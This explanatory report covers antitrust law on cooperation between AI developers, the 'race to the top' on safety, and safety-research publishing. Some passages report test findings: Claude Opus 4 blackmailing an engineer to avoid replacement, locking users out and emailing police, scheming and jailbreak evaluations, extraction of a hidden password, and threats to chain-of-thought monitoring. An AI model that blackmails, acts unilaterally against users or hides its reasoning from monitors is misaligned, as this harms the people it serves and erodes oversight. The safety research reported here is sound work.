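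The Justice Department sued GM, Ford, Chrysler, American Motors and their trade association. Under a 1955 agreement, the carmakers could use each other's patents on smog-reducing devices without paying royalties. The agreement resembled Volvo's open patent on a larger scale, except that only its members benefited. The department alleged that they had used it to avoid competing, and that they had agreed to introduce devices only on a common date, to limit publicity about their research, and to decide together what outside inventors' patents were worth.

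The complaint alleged that the carmakers could have fitted 1962 models nationwide with a device to control fumes from the crankcase, the lower part of the engine, but agreed to wait until 1963. It also alleged that they agreed to tell California they could not fit exhaust controls before the 1967 models. California law would require such controls once the state had approved at least two. In 1964 it approved four, all from outside manufacturers. The carmakers then fitted their own systems to 1966 models.

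The companies denied wrongdoing and settled in the autumn of 1969, before trial and without a fine, so no court decided whether the allegations were true. They promised to license the pooled patents to anyone without charge, to stop exchanging confidential information about their emissions research, and not to conspire to delay pollution controls. California's experience makes the claim about exhaust controls plausible, but the carmakers may have rushed out a system they would have preferred to test for longer.

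Free licences can help a technology spread once someone has developed it, but they also weaken the incentive to develop it, since any company in the pool can copy the result at once. The incentive was weaker still for pollution controls, because they added to the price of a car while the cleaner air benefited everyone, so few buyers would have paid extra for them. The main pressure came from regulators, who needed to know what was possible. If companies agreed to introduce new technology only at the same time, none of them could provide that proof ahead of the others, as Volvo's four-star car did in 1997.

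The settlement let the patents spread more widely and forbade the companies to coordinate their timing. The ban on exchanging confidential research may also have done harm, if engineers could no longer learn from each other's failures.

The European Commission made a similar distinction in 2021. It fined Volkswagen and BMW €875 million for agreeing with Daimler, the maker of Mercedes-Benz, not to compete on cleaning diesel exhaust better than the law required. Daimler escaped a fine because it had revealed the arrangement. The Commission accepted some of the companies' other cooperation, such as agreeing on a standard opening for refilling the cleaning fluid.

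### Two tests for agreements between competitors

American law on such agreements rests mainly on Section 1 of the Sherman Act of 1890, which forbids agreements "in restraint of trade". A literal reading would ban many ordinary contracts, so courts use two main tests, which Felstead (2025) describes in *Enabling Frontier Lab Collaboration to Mitigate AI Safety Risks*.

Some agreements, such as those to fix prices, divide up a market or restrict output, are automatically illegal, or illegal "per se". Courts consider them so likely to harm competition that they don't listen to the companies' reasons. For most other agreements, courts apply the "rule of reason", examining the agreement's purpose and effects in detail to decide whether its benefits to competition outweigh the harm. Most American cases fall under this test.

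Courts sometimes make exceptions when an industry cannot work without cooperation. Sports teams, for example, have to agree on the rules of the game before they can compete. Section 1 also doesn't cover a company that acts alone, because it applies only to agreements.

Under the rule of reason, courts count only benefits to competition in an agreement's favor. In 1978, the Supreme Court rejected an engineering society's argument that it had to ban competitive bidding because low bids would lead to unsafe buildings. Firms can argue that joint testing leads to better products, but they can't defend an agreement just by saying that competition itself is dangerous. This is awkward for AI developers, since the usual argument for cooperation is that a race between them could make them careless.

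The Justice Department and the FTC enforce the antitrust laws. State governments, competitors and customers can sue too, and private plaintiffs can win three times their losses. A firm therefore can't rely on a friendly administration for protection.

### Applying the tests to AI developers

Felstead thinks most safety cooperation between AI developers would probably be legal. Sharing test results and incident reports would usually fall under the rule of reason. The danger is that firms may reveal other information in the process. For example, a developer that tests a rival's unreleased model may learn when it will go on sale or what it can do, and could adjust its own plans.

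| What the developers agree to do | Likely test | Main legal danger |
|---|---|---|
| Test each other's models or share incident reports | Weighing benefits and harms | Revealing prices, release dates or product plans |
| Set common safety standards | Weighing benefits and harms | Writing a standard that shuts out a competitor |
| Pause development together | Possibly automatic illegality | Restricting output |
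| Charge a minimum price to pay for safety work | Automatic illegality | Fixing prices |
| Leave business customers to one firm and consumers to another | Automatic illegality | Dividing the market |

An agreement to pause is the hardest case. In 2023, the researchers Jide Alaga and Jonas Schuett proposed a scheme in which developers test their models for dangerous capabilities. If a model fails, its developer stops training and releasing it. The developer also notifies the others, which pause work on similar models. They all resume once they have studied the danger and put adequate safeguards in place.

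Felstead compares four ways of organising a pause. If each developer decides for itself whether to pause, there is no agreement and little legal risk. If the developers sign a contract to pause together, a court could treat it as an automatically illegal limit on output. Each developer could instead make a separate agreement with the same outside auditor, which would tell all of them to stop when one model failed. That may still look like a joint limit on output, but objective tests and an independent auditor would give the developers a better argument that the rule of reason should apply. If a law required the pause, obeying it would not violate antitrust law.

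OpenAI has already promised something close to a pause. Its charter says that if a safety-conscious project comes close to building artificial general intelligence first, OpenAI will "stop competing with and start assisting this project". OpenAI could stop alone without breaking Section 1, but assisting a rival would require the rival's consent, and the two would then have an agreement. The charter does not define when a project is close enough or careful enough, so a court would have little to judge until the companies worked out the details.

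An AI pause differs from the alleged smog agreement because the carmakers were accused of delaying equipment that reduced harm, while AI developers would be delaying a product that might cause it. But a pause would also keep a lagging developer from falling further behind. Competitors and customers would therefore have reason to ask whether the danger was real, especially if the developers chose the tests and interpreted the results themselves.

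### Should safety cooperation be exempt?

*How Antitrust Can Promote AI Safety Collaborations* (Felstead, 2026), an article in the law and national security publication Lawfare, focuses on how uncertainty deters firms from cooperating in ways that are legal. Anthropic has asked regulators to clarify what AI firms may do together. The article proposes two changes to legislation and two steps regulators could take without Congress.

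Congress could extend the National Cooperative Research and Production Act. The law already requires courts to judge many joint research projects under the rule of reason, and it limits damages to a plaintiff's actual losses for firms that notify the government. It excludes agreements to restrict output, so Felstead would add an exception for pauses that respond to a specific danger, last for a limited time and are open to review.

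Alternatively, Congress could copy the antitrust exemption it created in 2015 for companies that share information about cyberattacks. The Law Reform Institute has drafted a bill that would protect firms when they exchange information or assistance to prevent, investigate or reduce a "frontier model risk". Under the bill, the Justice Department and the FTC could still ask a court to stop anticompetitive conduct.

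The two agencies could also reissue their guidelines on cooperation between competitors, which they withdrew in December 2024, and add explicit protection for AI safety research. The old guidelines presumed that some cooperation was lawful, including many projects in which the partners held no more than 20% of the market. That presumption would not help the largest AI developers much. Firms can also ask the Justice Department to review a plan in advance. The department may reply that it intends to sue or that it does not, or it may decline to say. Even a favourable answer does not stop the department or private parties from suing later.

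An antitrust exemption may be unnecessary. Felstead concedes that it is unclear whether genuine safety cooperation would break the law, and two leading AI developers tested each other's public models in 2025 without an exemption. Felstead suggests fear of regulators may explain why they did not test unreleased models, but a wish to protect trade secrets would explain it equally well. An exemption would change little if AI firms are using antitrust law as an excuse for not cooperating, as self-driving-car companies may sometimes use privacy.

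A more serious objection is that only a few firms develop the most capable models. Felstead accepts that the AI industry shows signs of concentration, which others dispute, and does not want to exempt developers entirely from antitrust scrutiny. California could expose the carmakers' delay because outside manufacturers had working devices. If every leading AI developer joined the same agreement, there might be nobody left to show that a safeguard was affordable or that a pause had lasted too long.

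The wording of an exemption matters for the same reason. Almost any discussion of a new model, including its planned release date, could involve information "relating to" its risks. Congress could protect the exchange of test results, incident reports and safeguards but exclude prices, release dates and agreements to delay. It could also require the firms to offer what they share to other developers on equal terms, much as the 1969 settlement opened the carmakers' patents to outsiders. Some findings would also help attackers, so an outside body might have to decide who could see them.

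## How do AI firms compete on safety, and who rewards them?

AI developers can probably cooperate on safety without breaking antitrust law, but so far they mostly work on it as competitors. Anthropic, which makes the Claude models, argues that this competition can make the whole industry safer. Others expect it to reward whoever moves fastest. Much depends on who pays for safety and whether they can tell if a firm is as careful as it claims to be.

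### The "race to the top"

Dario Amodei, his sister Daniela and five other former OpenAI employees founded Anthropic, partly because they thought OpenAI was putting commercial products ahead of safety. Anthropic says in its statement of company values, *Making AI systems you can rely on*, that it wants to start a "race to the top on safety", in which developers have to compete to build the safest systems.

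Anthropic's strategy is to build models that compete with the best and show that a careful firm can still win customers. Rivals would then have to match its safeguards or lose business, and they could no longer object that safety is unaffordable. Volvo's four-star car put similar pressure on European carmakers in 1997. According to TIME's *Inside Anthropic*, Amodei also argues that finding out how dangerous powerful AI is requires building and studying it.

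For competition on safety to work, customers must recognise a safer model and prefer it, and rivals must copy the safeguards as well as the safety claims. Anthropic must also keep up with its rivals without abandoning the caution it wants them to copy, though keeping up may push them to go faster.

### The collective-action argument

*The Role of Cooperation in Responsible AI Development* (Askell, Brundage and Hadfield, 2019), written when all three worked at OpenAI, explains why competition could make AI less safe. A careful developer spends more on testing, may turn down profitable products, and may lose the advantage of being first. In most industries, customers, courts and regulators give companies reasons to be careful anyway. Askell and colleagues thought these incentives were weaker in AI, because buyers cannot judge a complex model and some of the harm falls on people who never bought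 it. Each firm may then invest less in safety than it would if it could trust its rivals to invest too.

They listed five conditions that make cooperation more likely:

- developers trust one another;
- everyone gains a lot if all of them cooperate;
- a firm loses little if it cooperates and the others do not;
- a firm gains little by exploiting the others' caution;
- everyone loses a lot if nobody cooperates.

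A race to the top would help mainly with the third and fourth conditions. If customers prefer careful firms, a firm loses less by being cautious, even when its rivals are careless. The two arguments therefore disagree mainly about how strongly buyers reward safety, and less about how firms behave.

Askell and colleagues assumed that being first brings at least a moderate advantage, but acknowledged that this might be wrong. Later entrants can learn from the leader's research and wait for clearer rules. A firm with a large lead has less reason to sacrifice safety for speed, so the risk of this is greatest when several firms are nearly level.

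### An experiment with 338 players

Fernández Domingos and Han (2026), in *Falling Behind Drives Unsafe Development in an Idealised AI Race Experiment*, had people play such a race online. Players competed in pairs, each in the role of a company developing a technology. In every round, both chose Safe or Unsafe development at the same time. Safe moved a player forward one step and Unsafe one and a half. Unsafe also earned more points in each round:

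| Player's choice | Rival chose Safe | Rival chose Unsafe |
|---|---|---|
| Safe | 1 | 0.6 |
| Unsafe | 2.4 | 2 |

The race lasted at least five rounds, and then had a 20% chance of ending after each additional round, which gave an average of nine. The player in front won 100 points, and players who tied split them. But a player who won or tied could suffer a setback and lose everything, with probability

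*q* = *p*<sub>max</sub> × (Unsafe rounds / all rounds)

Different groups faced a maximum chance of losing everything (*p*<sub>max</sub>) of 10%, 60% or 90%. With a 60% maximum, someone who chose Unsafe in six of nine rounds had a 40% chance of losing everything.

Over nine rounds, two players who always chose Safe would each earn 59 points. Two who always chose Unsafe would average about 61 points at a maximum risk of 10%, 27 at 60% and 7 at 90%. At the higher risks, both players would do far better if both stayed safe, but a single Unsafe choice against a rival who always chose Safe would be enough to win the whole prize.

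The researchers had predicted that players would be more cautious at the 90% maximum than at 60%, but found no significant difference. Players' general attitude to risk, measured beforehand, did not predict their choices either. The finding about falling behind comes from exploratory analyses the researchers ran after these predictions failed.

The clearest pattern was that players responded to each other. Among players who were tied with their rival and had just chosen Safe, the odds of choosing Unsafe next were about 1.8 times as high if the rival had just chosen Unsafe. When both had just chosen Safe, each step a player was behind raised the odds of choosing Unsafe by about a third. This second result was barely significant (*p* = 0.048), and it was not significant without players' first-round choices (*p* = 0.113). For players who had just chosen Unsafe against a Safe rival, the estimates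 suggest that being further behind slightly lowered the odds of choosing Unsafe again.

The experiment is therefore weak evidence that falling behind makes people reckless, and better evidence that recklessness spreads. Caution may spread too, as Anthropic hopes, since players were more likely to switch to Safe after their rival had played Safe. But the game had no customers who preferred a safer product, so it could not test the race to the top directly. The risk also fell only on the player who took it, whereas an AI disaster could hurt everyone.

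### Reliability and catastrophic risk

A business that buys an AI model wants it to follow instructions, avoid inventing facts and keep company secrets. It notices when the model fails and can switch to a competitor's. *Don't rely on a race to the top*, an essay critical of Anthropic's argument, accepts that this pressure leads to some safety improvements, because customers get upset when a model is unreliable and developers hurry to fix it.

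Safeguards against catastrophic risk mostly protect people other than the customers who pay for them. If a model helps someone make a biological weapon, most of the victims will not be customers of the firm that built the model, so a customer who pays extra for better safeguards gets only a tiny share of the benefit.

The developer may not bear the full cost of a catastrophe either. Suppose a safeguard costs $50 million and cuts the chance of a $1 trillion disaster by one in 10,000. The expected benefit to society is $100 million, so the safeguard is worth buying. But if everything the firm owns is worth $200 billion, it can lose no more than that, so its own expected benefit is only $20 million and it would not buy the safeguard if it cared only about profit.

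Research on making models follow human intentions can make them both more useful at work and less likely to act against their developers. But a model that reliably follows instructions is also more useful to criminals, unless its developer adds safeguards against misuse. So strong demand for reliable models does not show that customers will pay to prevent catastrophes.

### Who pays for safety?

The best evidence for Anthropic's argument comes from business customers. In *Anthropic is all in on 'AI safety'* (Kahn, 2025), a manager at the software company Salesforce said that customers in finance and health care had pushed it to work more closely with Anthropic because they thought Anthropic's models were more secure. But Kahn found that businesses were choosing Claude largely because it was better than its rivals at useful tasks, especially programming. Anthropic's executives described reliability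 and safety as almost inseparable, so it is hard to know how much customers were paying for either one.

Consumers are harder to win over with safety messages. Anthropic ran a television advertisement that showed a burning house, facial recognition in a crowd and rows of tombstones as a voice asked whether people could trust AI. OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, said he had thought it was satire. Gioino (2026), in *What Anthropic's Dario Amodei can learn from the airline industry's painful lesson*, argues that such messages impress engineers, investors and corporate buyers but make the public think all AI is dangerous. By the 1930s, airlines were so worried about making flying seem dangerous that they avoided pictures of mountains, night flights and even maintenance work in their advertisements.

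Amodei rejects that explanation. He blames public distrust on the industry's failure to deliver enough of its promised benefits, such as cures for diseases. Polls show that many people distrust AI, but they can't show whether Anthropic's warnings caused that distrust. Altman also had a commercial reason to mock the advertisement.

A safety reputation may still attract some consumers. Claude surged in Apple's App Store after Anthropic refused to let the American military use its models without restrictions, according to Atlas Daily's *Anthropic Rewrites Safety Pledge, Says It Will Race Rivals* (2026). Those consumers may have been rewarding a political stand or reacting to the publicity, rather than choosing a model they thought less likely to fail.

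Staff can reward a firm by joining it or punish it by leaving, as Anthropic's founders did. In July 2026, 1,386 employees of frontier AI firms signed *Pacing the Frontier* (2026), a statement asking the American government to support an international effort to develop ways of slowing automated AI research. They wrote that each company was under intense pressure not to slow down alone, which is close to the collective-action argument.

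The American government has so far punished Anthropic more visibly than rewarded it. In February 2026, President Trump said he had ordered federal agencies to stop using Anthropic's technology because the company would not let the military use its models for mass domestic surveillance or fully autonomous weapons. The Defense Department also labelled the company a "supply-chain risk". A district court largely sided with Anthropic in August, but an appeals panel upheld the label in September, and Anthropic has asked the full court to rehear the case, according to *Anthropic's S-1 risk factors include human extinction* (Nolan, 2026).

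### What Anthropic told investors

In October 2026, Anthropic filed to sell shares to the public. In its *Form S-1 Registration Statement* (2026), the firm says its legal form requires it to balance shareholders' financial interests, the interests of people affected by its conduct, and its stated purpose of developing AI responsibly for humanity's long-term benefit. An independent trust generally elects a majority of the board. The founders' special share carries 50.1% of the votes on most other shareholder matters.

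Outside shareholders therefore have little power to stop Anthropic from spending on safety or to make it spend more. According to *Anthropic Files Its S-1* (Mowshowitz, 2026), the trust may be a weaker check than it looks, because the founders and employees together can overrule it.

Anthropic also warns investors that its technology could pose "catastrophic or existential risks to humanity", and that the entire insurance industry might be unable to cover the harm from one AI catastrophe. It uses its models to write code and do safety research, so a misaligned model (one that pursues aims its developers did not intend) could undermine that work. Models have become better at hiding their objectives, which Anthropic expects may make their alignment harder to measure.

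These admissions are unusually frank, and competitors can read them too. But the warnings are not evidence that Anthropic is more careful than its rivals, because companies selling shares must disclose serious risks, and doing so helps protect them if investors later sue. In *Anthropic's IPO filing spends 69,800 words on AI's risks to investors*, Chakravorti (2026) complains that the company wrote little about the risks to anyone else.

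In its IPO filing, Anthropic lists its safety stance as a business risk that could bring "heightened scrutiny, political backlash, or disproportionate regulatory action" (Stanciuc, 2026, *Anthropic IPO filing warns of 'political backlash' over AI safety*). Mowshowitz thinks Anthropic plays down in the filing how much it would sacrifice for safety. He also points out that Anthropic's business plan depends on using AI to build better AI, and that the company expects to lose to its rivals if it does not achieve this. Investors are therefore buying shares in a company that is trying to speed up this process while also warning about it.

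### A report card for AI firms

AI has no equivalent of a crash-test rating. The closest is probably the Future of Life Institute's *AI Safety Index* (2026), published in July by a non-profit that works to reduce large-scale risks from technology. It grades nine companies on 37 indicators in six areas. These are the results for the top three:

| | Anthropic | OpenAI | Google DeepMind |
|---|---|---|---|
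| Risk assessment | C+ | C+ | C+ |
| Current harms | B- | C | C |
| Safety frameworks | B- | C+ | C |
| Existential safety | D+ | D+ | D |
| Governance and accountability | B | C | C- |
| Information sharing | B+ | B- | B- |
| Overall grade | C+ | C | C |
| Overall score, out of 4.3 | 2.66 | 2.28 | 2.01 |

Meta got a D+, the Chinese firms Z.ai and Alibaba Cloud each got a D-, and xAI, DeepSeek and Mistral failed. As with car ratings, the letter grades can mislead. OpenAI and Google DeepMind both got a C, but OpenAI was 0.02 short of the 2.3 needed for a C+, while Google DeepMind was only 0.01 above the minimum for a C.

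Seven experts on AI and its governance reviewed evidence about each company, decided how to weight the indicators, and graded the company in each area. The institute averaged their grades and kept the individual ones confidential, so outsiders can't see how much the experts disagreed. Crash testers rely mainly on physical measurements rather than this kind of expert judgment.

Only four of the 37 indicators are scores on standard safety benchmarks, which give different models the same questions or tasks. Most of the others concern what companies do, promise or disclose, such as whether they let outsiders test a model before release and how well they protect whistleblowers. A company could improve its grade by publishing a better safety framework without making its models safer. Nobody can check a grade for existential safety against a record of past catastrophes, whereas researchers in Sweden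 could compare Euro NCAP's stars with road injuries.

The index may also penalise companies for disclosing less. The Future of Life Institute surveyed the nine companies to fill gaps in the public evidence, and five responded. The three companies that failed were all among the four that did not respond. Their practices may well be worse, but reviewers also had less information about them.

Several indicators reward companies for publishing the standing instructions they give their models, describing how the models should behave, reporting serious incidents, and being open about extreme risks. Two more, in the existential safety category, cover a company's own technical safety research and its support for outside researchers.

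But five of the ten indicators under "information sharing" concern voluntary commitments, such as answering the institute's own survey and endorsing a 2025 statement on superintelligence. Another covers how companies engage with proposed safety laws. A good grade therefore does not show that a company has told its rivals how to prevent a dangerous failure.

It is also unclear whether the index makes companies compete harder. Meta rose from sixth to fourth place after publishing a more detailed safety framework, while xAI fell from fourth to seventh. Five American developers updated or expanded their frameworks, but legal deadlines in the United States and Europe were approaching, so regulation may explain much of the improvement.

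### Weaker pledges to pause

A firm can easily promise to be careful. Keeping that promise when doing so is expensive is better evidence that the firm is careful, because a careless firm would be less willing to accept the expense.

Anthropic had promised to delay developing or releasing models that could pose catastrophic risks. In February 2026 it revised this policy so that the promise no longer applies once Anthropic believes it has lost a "significant lead", Atlas Daily reported. Jared Kaplan, Anthropic's chief science officer, told TIME that one-sided commitments made no sense "if competitors are blazing ahead", according to NineTwoThree, a technology company. He argued that the world is no safer if one company pauses while others continue.

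Heidy Khlaaf, chief scientist at the AI Now Institute, a research group, accused Anthropic of dropping a "veneer of safety" that it had used in its marketing. In the AI Now Institute's *AI company Anthropic amends core safety principle amid growing competition in sector*, she also argues that the company has always focused too much on future catastrophes and too little on present harms, such as ordinary chatbot errors.

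The Future of Life Institute found that OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Meta, like Anthropic, had weakened or dropped pledges to pause unilaterally. Anthropic, OpenAI and the chief executive of Google DeepMind now support having the option of a pause, but only if competitors in several countries, including China, stop at the same time. They have not defined what would trigger a pause or who would decide when it ended.

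This is a serious problem for the race to the top. Leading developers adopted similar safety policies, so good practices may have spread between them. But when a commitment threatened to make Anthropic fall behind, it changed the commitment and cited its competitors as the reason. Kaplan's defence is reasonable, but it is also the collective-action argument.

### The delayed training run

Anthropic has taken some costly steps alone. It lost government business when it refused the military's terms, although that dispute was about how a customer could use its models, not how safely it builds them.

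On 30 November 2026, Amodei announced that Anthropic had delayed the main training of its next model by at least six weeks, from November to January, to improve its security and alignment. He wrote that no safety incident had prompted the decision (quoted in StanislavKrym, 2026, *Amodei Declares That Pretraining Is Paused For Six Weeks*). He called the delay very substantial, because leading American developers are rarely more than a few months apart. Anthropic will also wait 14 days before using each new frontier model for research that makes future models more capable. Amodei wants the law to require all frontier developers to wait 60 to 90 days.

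Forecasters have estimated how much time these steps would gain. *Reacting to Dario's "We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2"* (Lifland, 2026), from the forecasting group AI Futures Project, gives the figure for the training delay. *A 60-day waiting period would delay ASI by only 126 days* (Gould and Bostock, 2026) uses the group's model to estimate the effect of the waiting periods.

| Step | Estimated effect |
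|---|---|
| Six-week delay to one training run | Dangerous capabilities arrive 2 to 3 days later |
| 14-day wait after each new model | Superintelligence arrives 37 days later |
| 60-day wait after each new model | Superintelligence arrives 126 days later |

A waiting period applies to each new model, so its effect can add up. But it does not stop research, because developers can keep using their previous model, which is only slightly worse. The estimates depend on one group's assumptions about how quickly AI will speed up its own development, so the exact numbers of days deserve little confidence.

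Lifland considers Anthropic's plans a step in the right direction, but thinks making the risk very small would take many years of slowdown and probably an international agreement. Häggström (2026), in *Dario Amodei quantifies how much Anthropic is willing to pace the frontier*, more harshly compares Anthropic to a driver near a cliff in thick fog who slows from 90 to 85 km/h. Amodei answers that stopping AI development is neither feasible nor desirable, partly because authoritarian states might then build it first.

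The delay probably sets Anthropic back, even if it gives the world very little extra time. Outsiders can't easily verify how much, since only the company knows when it would otherwise have started training. Investors did not seem alarmed, as Anthropic's shares rose about 8% in early trading on the news, according to Parekh (2026), in *AI*, citing Reuters. One morning's trading is weak evidence, especially since investors may also have been reacting to the rules Amodei proposed for Anthropic's competitors in the same essay.

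### Critics and regulators

On 18 November, shortly before Anthropic's shares went on sale, the Center for AI Safety, an American non-profit, organised a statement calling the company "not a safe AI company". The signatories objected that Anthropic warns about self-improving AI while racing to build it first, The Next Web reported. They included the computer scientist Judea Pearl and Max Tegmark, a co-founder of the Future of Life Institute, which had ranked Anthropic first in July with a grade of only C+. The ranking and the statement are compatible, because the safest firm in an industry can still be unsafe. Signing a statement takes little effort, so the number of signatures is better evidence about Anthropic's reputation than about its models.

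Regulators can make false safety claims expensive. The FTC, which once penalised Volvo for its monster-truck advertisement, confirmed in October that it had subpoenaed Anthropic and OpenAI over possible violations of consumer-protection law. The agency sought documents on safety incidents and safeguards, CBS News reported, and later that month demanded testimony from Anthropic executives, according to Axios. Anthropic said the inquiry could bring significant costs and force it to change the design of its models.

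An inquiry does not establish wrongdoing. If the FTC punishes companies for safety claims that their internal records contradict, careless firms will find it harder to pass as careful. But companies might respond by making their claims too vague to disprove, or by writing less down about how their models fail.

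## Does competition on safety make AI firms share more or less?

AI firms publish a lot of safety research, but people who have worked at the largest ones also describe research that the firms never publish. Competition on safety could explain both, since it rewards a firm for showing that it is careful and for staying ahead of its rivals.

### Why publishing can pay

Safety research can improve a firm's standing with customers, regulators and, perhaps most of all, researchers. People who study AI safety build their careers on published work, so a firm that didn't let them publish would probably struggle to hire them. It might also lose the ones it had, as OpenAI lost Anthropic's founders partly over safety. Once one developer publishes its test results, a rival that publishes none may seem to be hiding bad ones.

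The best example of rivals publishing together is from the summer of 2025, when OpenAI and Anthropic each ran their internal safety tests on the other's public models. OpenAI (2025) tested Claude Opus 4 and Claude Sonnet 4 and compared them with four of its own models. Both companies switched off some safeguards outside the models that would have interfered with the tests.

In one group of tests, OpenAI hid a password in the model's standing instructions and then tried to extract it. When one message asked for an acrostic poem spelling out the password, Claude Opus 4 offered a poem about mushrooms instead. In another test, the same model recognised the trick and reasoned that it should give an empty reply, but then quoted the password while explaining why it would not respond.

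| What OpenAI tested | Claude Opus 4 and Sonnet 4 | OpenAI's o3 and o4-mini |
|---|---|---|
| Obeying standing instructions when a user contradicts them | Best of all the models | o3 slightly behind |
| Resisting jailbreaks, prompts designed to get around a model's safeguards | Weaker overall | Stronger overall |
| Answering factual questions without inventing things | Refused up to 70% of questions | Refused less, invented more |
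| Avoiding scheming, or deceiving people to pursue a hidden aim | Sonnet 4 among the best, Opus 4 weaker when it reasoned first | o3 among the best, o4-mini weak |

Anthropic also found problems when it tested OpenAI's models. According to Techzine's *Anthropic and OpenAI publish joint alignment tests* (2025), o3 behaved most robustly, but GPT-4o, GPT-4.1 and o4-mini helped with misuse more readily, including by giving detailed instructions for making drugs.

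Each company learned how its models failed on tests that its own staff had not designed. OpenAI found it useful that Anthropic had tested unusual areas outside OpenAI's priorities, such as whistleblowing. Other developers could copy the test designs and the examples in the reports.

The scores are less useful for ranking the companies. OpenAI's testers found some of the prompts by attacking OpenAI's own models and then replayed them on Claude, which gave Claude an advantage. OpenAI warned against drawing sweeping conclusions.

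The exercise was also good marketing. VentureBeat presented it as a way to help businesses choose between models, and OpenAI used its report to promote GPT-5, which it had launched before the results were published. Both companies were therefore competing on safety while sharing, which fits the optimistic argument. But they gave up little, since anyone could already use the models, and OpenAI was admitting to weaknesses in models it had begun to replace.

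### Warnings, test tools and training results

Many models now write out their reasoning, called a chain of thought, before they answer. A person or another model can read it for signs that the model intends to misbehave. *Chain of Thought Monitorability* (Korbak, Balesni and colleagues, 2025) calls this a fragile opportunity. A developer could lose it by changing what it rewards in training, or by building models that reason in numbers instead of words.

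Employees of OpenAI, Anthropic, Google DeepMind, Meta and Amazon helped write the paper. Competitors can use its warning at once, and a firm can give it without revealing how it trains its own models. Acting on the warning may put a firm at a much greater disadvantage than giving it. If a developer could build a better model by giving up readable reasoning, its rivals would have to do the same or fall behind.

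Developers also need a way to tell whether their models' reasoning is becoming harder to read. *A Pragmatic Way to Measure Chain-of-Thought Monitorability* (2025), by Google DeepMind researchers, offers a method that scores whether a reader can follow the reasoning and whether it includes the steps needed to reach the answer. The paper includes the full scoring prompt, which any capable model can run, so competitors can easily use the method too.

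A remedy is harder to transfer. *Monitorability Is Trainable* (2026) reports that newer models can do more without writing out their reasoning, which casts doubt on monitoring. It also reports that a suitable training objective can make the written reasoning more informative. A competitor could copy the objective but would still have to build it into its own training and check that the effect survived later training, which the researchers had not yet shown.

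Researchers in an Anthropic fellowship programme worked with another AI company, Thinking Machines Lab, to generate more than 300,000 scenarios in which a model must choose between competing principles. Models from Anthropic, OpenAI, Google and xAI often responded very differently. The scenarios also exposed contradictions in a model specification, the document that describes how a developer wants its model to behave. Another developer could use this method to check its own specification for contradictions.

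Anthropic has also published results about training methods. *Teaching Claude Why* (Kutasov and colleagues, May 2026) reports that training older Claude models to advise people on ethical dilemmas cut the models' own misbehaviour to about zero on one test of fictional dilemmas. Training directly on cases like those in the test improved the test scores but did not help in separate audits. A rival could reuse the first method, though it would have to write its own training material, and could avoid spending months on the second. Anthropic could have kept the negative result about the second method as a trade secret.

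### The argument about safety hoarding

Safety hoarding means holding back useful safety research for commercial advantage. An argument that circulated among AI safety researchers in 2025 gives several reasons why a frontier AI firm might do it:

- a method that rivals lack lets the firm advertise a safer model;
- a paper about an alarming failure can bring bad publicity or attract regulators;
- if a law later required a protection that only one firm had, its rivals might have to stop selling until they caught up;
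- a firm might save a result until the public cares more about safety, when it would make a bigger impression.

The last reason is the weakest, because reputations take years to build and another team could publish the same result in the meantime.

If firms do keep their safety research to themselves, other firms' safety teams and outside researchers will waste time repeating it. A competitor may also build more capable models without a protection that already exists.

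Several people with experience of AI firms have confirmed that the firms keep some safety research internal. The claim that they do this to gain an advantage is speculation, because the evidence comes from general accounts of how firms decide what to publish, which do not show why any particular safety method stayed secret.

Firms may also have innocent reasons for not publishing safety research. Writing a paper takes time that a researcher could spend on the next experiment. Much internal work is small improvements that would interest few outsiders, and publishing some of it would help people attack the models. These reasons probably explain most unpublished safety research. Still, the commercial motive is plausible, since employees of self-driving-car companies told Sandhaus and colleagues that they regarded safety knowledge as a competitive advantage.

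### What staff say about publication

In April 2025 the Financial Times reported that Google DeepMind had made it harder for its researchers to publish. The company imposed a six-month embargo on generative AI papers it considered "strategic" and required researchers to convince several staff members before publishing. Former researchers said it had become especially cautious about papers that could help competitors or make its Gemini models look less capable or less safe than rivals such as GPT-4.

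If those accounts are right, Google DeepMind's concern for its safety reputation made it less willing to publish. But the restrictions covered research in general, and the company published safety work afterwards, including the prompt for scoring written reasoning.

Calvin French-Owen, a former OpenAI engineer, wrote in July 2025 that much of the company's safety work remained unpublished. A former policy researcher there described a growing number of hurdles to publication, and said it was "much harder" to publish a problem without also publishing a solution. Such a rule would hold back warnings in particular, because researchers usually discover a danger before they know how to prevent it. A former member of OpenAI's Superalignment team, which studied how to control very capable AI, recalled being mostly free to publish. OpenAI disbanded that team in 2024, so this account may not reflect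 the company's later practice.

A senior Anthropic employee said in late 2023 that the company's policy was to publish safety research even when doing so hurt it commercially, though it did not publish everything. Another said in 2025 that researchers were "generally very free to publish things", but weighed a paper's usefulness against the effort of writing it.

These few informal accounts are mostly anonymous, and the people who gave them may have been loyal to their employer or unhappy with it. The accounts also predate the fierce competition of 2026. They suggest that firms competing on safety differ in how much they publish, so rivalry alone does not determine it.

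Researchers also share ideas in conversation. The former Superalignment researcher said that breakthroughs tend to "diffuse around informally". That may help firms whose staff live near one another in San Francisco, but it is less likely to help a developer in China.

### The penalty for candour

When Anthropic released its Claude 4 models in May 2025, it described how badly they could behave in tests. In a fictional scenario, Claude Opus 4 tried to blackmail an engineer to avoid being replaced. In other scenarios, the model had command-line access and instructions to take the initiative. When it discovered serious wrongdoing by its users, it sometimes locked them out of their systems or emailed journalists and the police.

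Much of the news coverage was hostile. Some readers thought Anthropic had designed Claude to report its users and was presenting this as a safety feature. In its own document, Anthropic had called such behaviour one of the "more concerning extremes". The company later ran similar blackmail tests on other developers' models, and several of those models also resorted to blackmail. Until then, the public had mainly heard about the problem in Claude, because Anthropic had looked for it and reported it.

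A developer that searches hard for failures will find more of them, so its published record can look worse than the record of a rival that hardly searches. Airlines would face the same problem if regulators ranked them by the number of incidents they reported. Competition on safety makes publishing these results more damaging, since rivals' sales staff can quote them to customers.

It is harder to show that bad publicity has made any firm publish less. Anthropic continued to publish unflattering findings. In December 2026 its interpretability team, which studies what happens inside models, wrote that alignment training "often generalizes poorly". Other firms may have decided to publish less after seeing the coverage of Claude, but they would be unlikely to say so.

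### What firms share through the Frontier Model Forum

Firms can avoid much of this penalty by telling each other about a problem without telling the public. The main organisation for this is the Frontier Model Forum, whose members are Amazon, Anthropic, Google DeepMind, Meta, Microsoft and OpenAI. They signed a voluntary agreement in March 2025 to exchange information on severe risks. The Forum's brief *Information Sharing, Incident Reporting, and Incident Response for Frontier AI Risks* (May 2026) sets out three kinds of information that the agreement covers.

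| Information | Examples |
|---|---|
| Vulnerabilities | Jailbreaks, or training data that someone has tampered with |
| Threats | Groups trying to steal or alter a model, and signs of how they operate |
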